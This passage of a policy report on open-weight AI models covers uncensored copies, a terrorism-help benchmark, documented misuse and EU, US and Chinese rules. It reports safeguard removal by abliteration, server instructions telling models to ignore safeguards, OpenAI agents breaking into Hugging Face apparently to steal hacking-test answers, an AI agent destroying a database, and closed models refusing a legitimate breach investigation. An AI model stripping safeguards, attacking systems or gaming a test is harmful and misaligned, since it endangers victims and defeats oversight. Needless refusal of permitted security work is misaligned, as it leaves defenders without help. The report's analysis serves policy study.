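Other counts differ because the researchers counted different things. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 original uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies that run more easily on ordinary computers. Counting the copies as separate models more than triples the total. 10a Labs had a language model do the sorting and didn't check its accuracy against human judgement, so the figures are approximate.

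Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) counted 11,598 uncensored models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, including some that never had safeguards. Their most striking figure, 19 million downloads, comes from one that never had them, Mistral-7B-v0.1. Many who downloaded it were probably developers looking for a plain model to fine-tune.

The number of uncensored models is growing fast. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. A free tool that automates abliteration appeared in late 2025. According to 10a Labs, the number of original uncensored models published per month rose from about 89 before the tool came out to about 338 afterwards.

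New uncensored versions also appear quickly. Sokhansanj found that they tended to come in bursts after major open releases, and gpt-oss had hundreds within about six weeks. A developer should assume that an uncensored version of its model will exist almost as soon as it releases the weights.

The counts are still weak evidence about the gravest dangers. Downloads can exceed users, since someone who runs a model on a new machine may download it again. Most of the copies are also fairly weak. In the 10a Labs data, 41% of the models have between 3 and 8 billion weights, small enough for a good laptop. One uncensored copy of the best open model could be more dangerous than thousands of these.

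Removing the copies is difficult, even though three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found. One of those accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies, but other people had already copied its models. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they studied had spread to five other platforms. In November 2026, Stokel-Walker reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the site had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others remained. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the automated tool, told NPR that he was working to keep it available if platforms started removing abliterated models.

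Removal may still be worth doing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though not to motivated ones. Those casual users are the opportunists who gained most from open release in Commey's calculation.

### How readily models help with terrorism

In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism published the first results of a benchmark that tests whether AI models will help terrorists. The pilot covered 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed, and graded nearly 2,500 answers, or about 90 per model. It tested 26 of the 152 ways the organisation had listed in which terrorists might misuse AI. The requests came in three versions, in which the user admitted a harmful purpose, gave no purpose, or claimed to be a researcher.

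The models refused 57% of requests outright and answered another 15% after warning the user. About a third of all answers gave real help beyond what an ordinary web search would return. Models complied with 17% of requests when the user admitted wanting to cause harm and 42% when the user claimed to be doing research, a claim a terrorist could falsely make to an open or closed model.

The two safest models were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open model from Abu Dhabi, so openness didn't determine which models behaved best. The sample also included two uncensored copies of open models, which complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Falcon3's result is useful to a school choosing a chatbot, but the model's refusals offer little protection against someone who removes them or downloads a copy without them.

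Each test consisted of a single text prompt and a single answer, with no follow-up questions, images or tools. Tech Against Terrorism therefore treats its figures as lower bounds. That is reasonable for the models' willingness to help, because a real user would rephrase a refused request and try again. They aren't necessarily lower bounds on harm, since most beginners in the Massachusetts laboratory trial failed even with unfiltered models. The tests also covered only four closed models, too few for a fair comparison with open ones.

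### Misuse that people have documented

The clearest harm comes from open image models, which people use to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Kapoor and colleagues considered the marginal risk of these images serious in 2024. Sokhansanj describes using such models for fraudulent deepfakes and pornography as routine, and notes that they are usually much smaller than language models, so more people can modify and run them at home. The harm is also easier to establish than harm from text, because a fake sexual image harms the person it depicts as soon as somebody shares it, while a scam message has to deceive someone first.

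Language models contribute to sexual abuse too. Lin and colleagues found 52 web services that used uncensored models, many of them for erotic role-play, and report that some of the role-play these models generate involves children. One service reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. Closed systems have this problem too, since NPR reports that people have used popular chatbots to make deepfake images of child sexual abuse.

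For fraud and malware, there is more evidence of intent than of damage. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models. It classed 25% as malicious by design, meaning they were built for hacking, fraud, malware or similar purposes. The other 75% could serve honest or harmful purposes. Together, all 1,643 had about 11,600 stars, or about seven each. GitHub users give stars to projects they like, so most of these applications probably have few users, although criminals have good reason not to star the ones they use.

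Lin and colleagues also found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums, where experienced users taught newcomers to build cheap alternatives to the criminal chatbots on sale. NPR describes the evidence of misuse as anecdotal. In one case, someone on a cybercrime forum wanted help with scam calls, and another user recommended the tool for removing refusals. In another, a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research an attack. These cases show that criminals and extremists want such models, but not how much money anyone has stolen with them or whether the same people would have managed without them.

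ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the security firm malspark found five "uncensored" models rigged to infect the computers of people who ran them. Users had downloaded the models 2,428 times by 27 November 2026, but the number of infections may be much lower because the attackers had added the trigger to two of the models only the day before.

It is harder to establish that an open language model was essential to a serious attack. Help Net Security's *JadePuffer returns with ransomware built to target AI models and infrastructure* (2026) describes an extortion campaign in which, according to the security company Sysdig, an AI agent broke into a server, destroyed a database and later returned with new ransomware. Sysdig's researchers recognised the AI partly by the running commentary in its code and how quickly it corrected its mistakes. These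 signs suggest that a language model was used, but researchers can't tell from them whether its weights were open. In November, Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* described a ransomware attack on schools carried out partly by a person and partly by an AI agent.

To call an open model essential to an attack, investigators would have to identify the model and show that the attackers couldn't have succeeded with a closed one. Closed models can also cause serious damage. OpenAI's agents carried out the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which Hugging Face believes was an attempt to steal the answers to a hacking test, according to the technical report quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

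That break-in also illustrates why people hear more about the misuse of closed models. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had records of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions but didn't know whether they came from a jailbroken closed model or an unrestricted open one. Five days later, OpenAI identified the agents as its own. They had left traces on OpenAI's systems, which the developer of an open model wouldn't have had if a criminal had run the model on their own machine.

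The misuse of Claude relevant to biological weapons was discovered in much the same way. A list of known cases will therefore undercount misuse of open models. But monitoring may not explain the whole difference. The best closed models are also more capable, so a criminal who thinks he can avoid detection has a reason to prefer them.

### Hugging Face's use of an open model

The strongest documented case of an open model helping defenders comes from the same attack, which lasted from 9 to 13 July. To work out what the intruder had done, Hugging Face first sent records of the attack to closed models. These refused much of the work because the records were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish a company investigating a break-in from someone planning one. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies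 the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, the open model from Z.ai, on its own computers. The company used it to reconstruct the timeline, work out which passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days.

Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it isn't a neutral judge of how much time it saved. But OpenAI, which makes most of its money from closed models, confirms that Hugging Face was already investigating with its own open-source models when the two companies' teams made contact.

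Hugging Face writes that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models. Giving verified security teams less filtered access to those models would fix part of the problem. But it wouldn't provide the second benefit Hugging Face reports, which is that the attacker's data, including stolen passwords, never left the company's systems. A bank or hospital would have the same reason to keep its records in-house during a break-in.

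The case is weaker support for releasing the most capable models immediately, because GLM-5.2 was good enough for this job despite being months behind closed models at hacking. Hugging Face also reports using Z.ai's own release, not an uncensored copy, so the case doesn't show that defenders need models without refusals. Such models do have legitimate uses. NPR's examples include cybersecurity research, catching criminals, and police simulations of terrorist attacks.

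### Research with open weights

Ordinary use of open models is widespread. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open models and counted more than 3 billion downloads between November 2023 and March 2026. The 43.1 million downloads of uncensored models reported by Sokhansanj equal about 1.4% of that total, although the two studies cover different models and periods. Neither figure shows how many downloads were for research, because download counts don't record who downloaded a model or why.

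Open weights have been valuable to researchers. Hossain and colleagues' attacks on refusals, Deeb and Roger's test of unlearning and Agarwal's audit of Kimi K3 all required the weights. A closed developer could have let outsiders do some of this work, but it would have decided who took part and what they were allowed to change.

The same kind of research has also made misuse easier. Lin and colleagues trace abliteration, the quick method people now use to remove refusals, to studies of how models represent refusals internally. Safety researchers also learned from those studies why refusals are so fragile. The research and the uncensored copies partly come from the same work, so it would be misleading to treat the research as purely beneficial or the copies as purely harmful.

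No one knows how much safer this research has made people. Counting published papers would show how active the field is, but it would be a poor measure of safety, just as the number of uncensored copies is a poor measure of harm.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose that nobody has ever carried out a mass-casualty attack with the help of an open model. If *n* people have seriously tried and each had a chance *p* of succeeding, the probability of this clean record is

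$$(1-p)^n$$

The table shows the highest success rate at which a clean record would still have at least a 5% chance of happening.

| Serious attempts so far | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

So the same record could mean that the models are nearly useless to terrorists, or that hardly any terrorists have tried them. Only the first explanation would be reassuring about the next, slightly better model. The developer of a closed model can at least search its logs for attempts and estimate *n*, but the developer of an open one can't.

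Fraud is different because scams happen constantly, but victims rarely find out which model wrote the message. Suppose criminals have used open models in 500 successful scams, and investigators have a 1 in 1,000 chance of identifying the model in each. The chance that they have identified none of these cases is 61%. A lack of confirmed cases is therefore much weaker evidence about fraud than about pandemics. Nobody could overlook a pandemic, although investigators might never learn that AI had helped to cause it.

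The lack of records isn't evidence of large hidden harm either, because there would also be no records if nobody had misused open models. Showing such harm would take other evidence, such as a rise in scams that criminals couldn't have written without AI, along with some reason to think the AI was open.

### Monitoring from outside

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes how the security companies SentinelOne and Censys scanned the internet for 293 days, looking for machines that run open models through the popular program Ollama. They found 175,108 machines in 130 countries that outsiders could reach. At least 201 of them had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards.

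Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that the researchers could read the instructions of about a quarter of the models and judged that 7.5% of those, or just under 2% of all the models they observed, could enable harm. But by default Ollama accepts connections only from the user's own machine, so the scan found only people who had changed that setting and would miss a careful criminal who hadn't.

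The number of applications built on uncensored models is probably a better guide to their use than the number of copies. 10a Labs found that the number of new GitHub applications built on these models began to rise in mid-2025, months before the automated tool multiplied the supply of models, so counting only copies would have dated the surge too late. The rise coincided with Ollama making uncensored models easier to install.

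Hosting companies can see some of the rest, particularly for models too large to run at home. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. But there is commercial demand. Venice.ai commissioned an uncensored model and sells access to it, and 10a Labs found 73 repackaged versions of that model on Hugging Face.

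Developers could also build watermarks into a model, so that its text carries hidden patterns identifying it as the model's output. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that watermarks can't prevent misuse, but can help investigators trace harmful content to its source afterwards. It also warns that sophisticated attackers often get around such measures. Watermarks are therefore more likely to identify careless offenders than skilled ones.

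Two simple improvements would address the largest gaps. Hugging Face could publish how many distinct accounts download each uncensored model, without naming anyone. This would give a better idea of the number of users, though it would miss downloads made without an account. Police and security companies that find a model on a criminal's computer could also record which model it was and what it had contributed. Those reports would cover only criminals who get caught, but regular reports could show whether criminals are switching from closed models to open ones.

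## Standards and laws for open release

In a staged release, a developer widens access to a model step by step, and takes each step only if the evidence from the previous one is good enough.

### From GPT-2 to a sequence of stages

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, publishing the smallest of four versions in February and the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. It reported no strong evidence of misuse during that time. But how people used a small version didn't show what they would do with a better one. In newer designs for staged release, the developer keeps the model the same and widens access to it.

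Özcan and colleagues propose tiered access to models. Researchers approved to download models above a danger threshold would have to meet security conditions like those of dbGaP and UK Biobank, which share genetic and health data with approved scientists. Other researchers could experiment in a "sandbox", a closed environment where they can use the model without obtaining its weights. Government AI safety institutes would set the thresholds, since formal international standards take too long. Developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough to release.

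Thinking Machines Lab describes in more detail the steps before a model's weights are published. Selected defenders first use the model on the developer's computers. Vetted defenders can then fine-tune it there, while the developer monitors what they do and can cut them off. Vetted safety researchers study the model's internal workings, and the public gets monitored access before anyone can download the weights. The company stresses that the sequence needn't end in publication. It hasn't yet specified what evidence should justify each step or what should halt the process, but it plans to publish a fuller framework.

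The table suggests how a developer might fill that gap for a model that is good at hacking.

| Stage | Evidence needed to continue | What would halt the release |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders use the hosted model | They have repaired most of the serious flaws it finds in common software | It finds flaws faster than people can repair them |
| Vetted defenders fine-tune it on the developer's computers | It stays well below the danger threshold even when they train it to attack | A fine-tuned version crosses the threshold |
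| Vetted researchers examine and alter its weights there | Removing the safeguards and adding better tools reveals no dangerous ability | A cheap change restores an ability that the developer thought it had removed |
| The public uses a monitored service | Misuse is rare and defenders can cope with it | Users carry out attacks that existing open models couldn't have helped with |
| Anyone downloads the weights | None | Nothing can |

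A hypothetical model completes one in ten simulated network attacks. Its developer has decided in advance to halt if any version completes three in ten. In the first two months, defenders use it to find 400 serious flaws and repair 350 of them, so the developer opens the fine-tuning stage. A vetted team then trains the model to attack as well as it can, and it completes five in ten.

The developer therefore withholds the weights. It can keep selling hosted access while it tries to remove the ability, or wait until companies are better protected against such attacks and then test again. If it had published the weights at the start, a criminal could have done the same fine-tuning in private.

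The developer has to set the limit of three in ten before it sees the results, because afterwards it will be tempted to raise it to six in ten. It also has to move quickly, because if each of the four hosted stages takes two months, the weights won't be released for eight months, and by then a rival may well have published a model that is as good.

### Weights for verified users only

A model that only approved people can download isn't open source under EU rules. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* says that under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence doesn't count as open source if it limits use to research or requires large users to get a further licence. Just Security objects to export controls on open models because developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloads one, which would destroy "the core of open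 access".

Verified access would still give an approved hospital most of the benefits of open weights. But a newspaper in a country with a hostile government might never get approval, and a student with a good idea probably wouldn't apply. So restricted weights can replace open ones for established institutions, but not for people who value open weights because using them requires no one's permission.

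They are also hard to contain. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them online for anyone to download. If *n* recipients each have a chance *p* of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each recipient has a 0.5% chance of leaking the model's weights within a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 20 recipients and 63% with 200. A leak from UK Biobank would harm the people whose records got out, but one leaked copy of a model's weights gives criminals everywhere the same access as an open release. The developer could mark each copy to identify who leaked it, which might deter careless recipients.

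A developer should send weights to hundreds of outsiders only if it could accept the weights becoming public. For more dangerous models, giving outsiders access in a sandbox is much safer, although the developer might be reluctant to host work that embarrasses it.

### What EU law requires of open models

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Open-source developers are exempt from some duties unless their model has "systemic risk", meaning its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

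| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft | No | Yes |

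The exemption also requires a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model, and it doesn't apply if the developer charges for the model. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) notes that the Act doesn't define "open source", so the Commission has some freedom to interpret the term.

The law presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate of that number is six times the weights the model uses for each token, times the number of tokens in training. DeepSeek reported 37 billion and 14.8 trillion for its V3 model of December 2024, which gives

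$$6\times(37\times10^{9})\times(14.8\times10^{12})\approx3.3\times10^{24}$$

That is a third of the threshold, and the model was among the best open ones of its time. Newer models may well exceed the threshold, but efficient developers can evidently get close to the frontier while staying below it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities, so the law can cover such models if officials act in time.

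Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Those who sign its safety chapter must define in advance which risks they would accept, and may put a model on the market only if it stays within those limits. The Code resembles the staged design, except that each developer sets its own limits. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta refused to sign in July 2025.

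The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model (etailment, *EU-Kommission* (2026)). Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1, have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI's gpt-oss came out three days after that cutoff, so it gets no extension.

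The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some were about safety, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients, though the Commission hasn't published the list. A request doesn't mean that a company has broken the law.

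If a developer's answers aren't good enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. This is easier when the weights are public. The EU's Joint Research Centre is already evaluating Chinese open-weight models on its own secure computers, without negotiating special access with their developers (LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026)). But regulators who get the weights this way can't start evaluating a model until everyone else can download it too.

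### Duties for copies that nobody controls

Under the Act, a developer whose model has systemic risk must track and report serious incidents after release. If the model is open, the developer can do this only from outside, for example by searching sites such as Hugging Face for modified versions, testing the popular ones, and giving victims and police an address to write to. It can't see private copies. The Code recognises this difficulty and, as Özcan and colleagues explain, encourages open developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, on documentation, and on warning the people who build on their models.

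People who modify a model seldom take on any of these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, they become responsible as developers only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The long fine-tuning attack in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, so someone who uploads an uncensored version is far below the limit. The limit is sensible for a hospital that adapts a model to its paperwork, but it also exempts people who remove the safeguards from the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Other laws may still apply to what they do with the result.

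The power to recall a model is similarly limited. If the Commission ordered a recall of a closed model, the developer could switch it off for every European customer. The developer of an open model could delete its download page, and law-abiding companies would probably stop using their copies, but criminals wouldn't.

A duty to repeat the safety tests as attackers' methods improve would be more useful. Hospitals and banks could learn from the new results what attackers can now do, and the duty could stop the developer from relying on outdated results when it releases a successor model.

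### American policy on open weights

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open-weight models for signs of danger but not to restrict them yet. The Biden administration's export rule of January 2025 was consistent with this advice. It controlled the weights of certain closed models but excluded published ones, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

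In 2026, the US government restricted closed models much more severely than it has ever restricted open ones. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off worldwide. The government later withdrew the requirement, but Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026) describes how it made European companies more interested in Chinese open models, which no foreign government can switch off.

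That same month, President Trump ordered a voluntary programme in which companies submit their most advanced models for government review. On 4 August, officials told AI companies that the programme would not cover open-weight models, according to two people who spoke to Reuters (The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*). Chinese open models are exempt too, and the government may never publish the programme's rules (The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*). Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the same day that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, and that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours.

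The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds. The 2024 advice was to leave open models unrestricted while watching them closely, and testing is a large part of that. The tests are also voluntary, so including open models would have restricted nobody. Tech Policy Press argues convincingly that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that this doesn't justify exempting them from duties to reduce risk. The government still tests some open models, but developers don't have to wait for the results before releasing them. Government experts assessed Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights, and later rated GLM-5.3 the open model most capable of hacking.

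### The November proposals on Chinese models

American companies use Chinese open models heavily. Uren (2026) reports in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that in August 2026, 60% of American traffic on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token.

In November, Reuters reported that Trump administration officials were considering making US companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models (Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). It wasn't clear whether the idea had much support. Two days later, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee published a joint report with 12 recommendations, including banning Chinese models from federal systems and contracts and removing them from sensitive functions in critical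 infrastructure (Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*).

One measure is already binding. In October, the government ordered its agencies and contractors to remove DeepSeek's products, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order for civilian agencies cites technical vulnerabilities and DeepSeek's duty to give the Chinese government certain access.

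These measures have different aims, but politicians tend to group them under "national security". A simple way to distinguish the aims is to ask whether a measure would still make sense if an American company had published the same model.

| Measure | Main aim | Would it make sense for an American model? | Effect on a criminal with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove DeepSeek from federal contracts | Protect government data | Only if the model had similar flaws | None |
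| Make companies disclose their use of Chinese models | Reduce dependence on China | No | None |
| Sanction developers that copied American models | Protect intellectual property | Partly | None now, but later models might be weaker |
| Give American open developers more computing power | Compete with China | Yes | More models to choose from |
| Share information about threats and strengthen defences | Reduce harm from attacks | Yes | Attacks succeed less often |

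Most of the proposals would therefore do little about misuse, though that doesn't make them unreasonable. A government has good reason to worry about software from a rival power in its electricity grid, and about depending on a supplier that could change its terms. Those are reasons to restrict who uses Chinese models, but someone who fears bioterrorism should care about what a model can do, regardless of where it comes from.

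The House report gives some evidence of misuse, describing break-ins at several large South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is one of the more serious known attacks involving such a model. But DeepSeek also sells hosted access, so the attack doesn't by itself show that the attacker needed the weights. Either way, an American ban wouldn't have affected an attacker in another country.

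Uren finds the report vague about the security risks of using Chinese models and thinks competition is the bigger concern. By mid-October, the US government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on its trade blacklist over the alleged copying (Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). In late November, an official told Reuters that White House policy was "strong support" for open-weight models (The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*). On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across many industries (Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

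### China's rules and the international report

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, cover services offered to the public in China, whether the model behind them is open or closed. Özcan and colleagues describe the rules as mostly concerned with controlling content and protecting intellectual property and users' rights, with much less emphasis on testing advanced models for unexpected abilities. A Chinese company can therefore face strict rules on its chatbot's output in China but much looser ones on publishing weights that could help someone abroad hack a bank.

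This may change for reasons unrelated to safety. The House report notes that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Such a limit would be effective only if the weights were not published. Huxiu warns that Chinese developers who commit to European rules might face restrictions at home on exporting weights.

No international agreement covers open release. The closest thing to a shared assessment is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts and backed by about 30 countries and international organisations. It recognises both the benefits of open weights, particularly for people with fewer resources, and the problems of removable safeguards, unmonitored use and copies that can't be recalled. The report doesn't recommend policies, so a government could accept all its findings and still choose either to allow open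 release or to restrict it.

### Which developers the rules reach

Özcan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers had no shared standard for open release. That is still true, although there are now many more rules.

| Rule | Binding? | Whom it reaches | Does it set a level of danger above which weights must stay private? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Developers who offer a model in the EU, including as a download | No |
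| EU Code of Practice | No | Companies that sign | Each company sets its own |
| American testing programme | No | Developers of closed models who volunteer | No |
| China's 2023 measures | Yes | Services for the public in China | No |
| DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 | No | DeepSeek | Yes, but by expert judgement |

The binding rules don't specify when a model is too dangerous to publish, and the rules that come closest are voluntary. A developer can abandon a voluntary policy when a rival gets ahead, which is when the policy would matter most.

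On paper, EU law has the widest reach, because a download in Europe counts as offering the model there. A Chinese company that wants European customers has a reason to comply, but it can instead write a licence that excludes Europe, as Tencent has done for some of its Hunyuan models. Law-abiding European companies would then lose access to the model, though criminals there could still download it. According to Huxiu, no Chinese AI developers were among the roughly 190 organisations that signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content. That code has little to do with dangerous abilities, but their absence suggests they aren't eager to sign up to European standards.

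Whether one country's rules matter depends on how many of the leading open developers they cover. Suppose three developers will be ready to publish a dangerous model in 6, 8 and 9 months, and a rule delays every developer it covers by a year.

| Developers covered | When the public gets a dangerous model | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| None | Month 6 | None |
| The fastest | Month 8 | 2 months |
| The two fastest | Month 9 | 3 months |
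| All three | Month 18 | 12 months |

Covering the third developer gains three times as much as covering the first two. This supports the argument in Just Security that shutting down American open-weight development wouldn't slow China and would drive the rest of the world towards Chinese models. An American restriction would gain even less than the delays in the first row, since American developers aren't currently the fastest. Nvidia's best open model scored 47.7 on one general index when Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 53.9 (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026)).

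But the argument doesn't apply equally to every country. Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, which publish most of the strongest open models, are all Chinese, so a Chinese rule could cover the whole leading group. That would gain time until the next developers, many of them American, caught up. If Congress gives the American developers more computing power while the government keeps them out of its tests, they will catch up sooner. Each country could then fairly say that its own restraint would achieve little.

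In the equation for the window, R is the time people still need to get ready. The EU's record is a rough guide to how much of that time standards will take. Drafting the Code of Practice took a little over nine months, and the Commission couldn't enforce the duties behind it for another year. If experts began writing a threshold for open release in December 2026 and worked at the same pace, they would finish in September 2027. Open models will probably match GPT-6 Astra at hacking between January and July 2027, so the standard would be two to eight months late for that ability, even if every developer adopted it at once. It could still be in time for abilities that closed models don't have yet.

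Some of the work can begin without a new standard. The Commission can already require the developer of a model with systemic risk to explain how it tested for that risk, including how the model behaves with its safeguards removed. It can fine the developer for a misleading answer, and run the test itself if the answer is inadequate.
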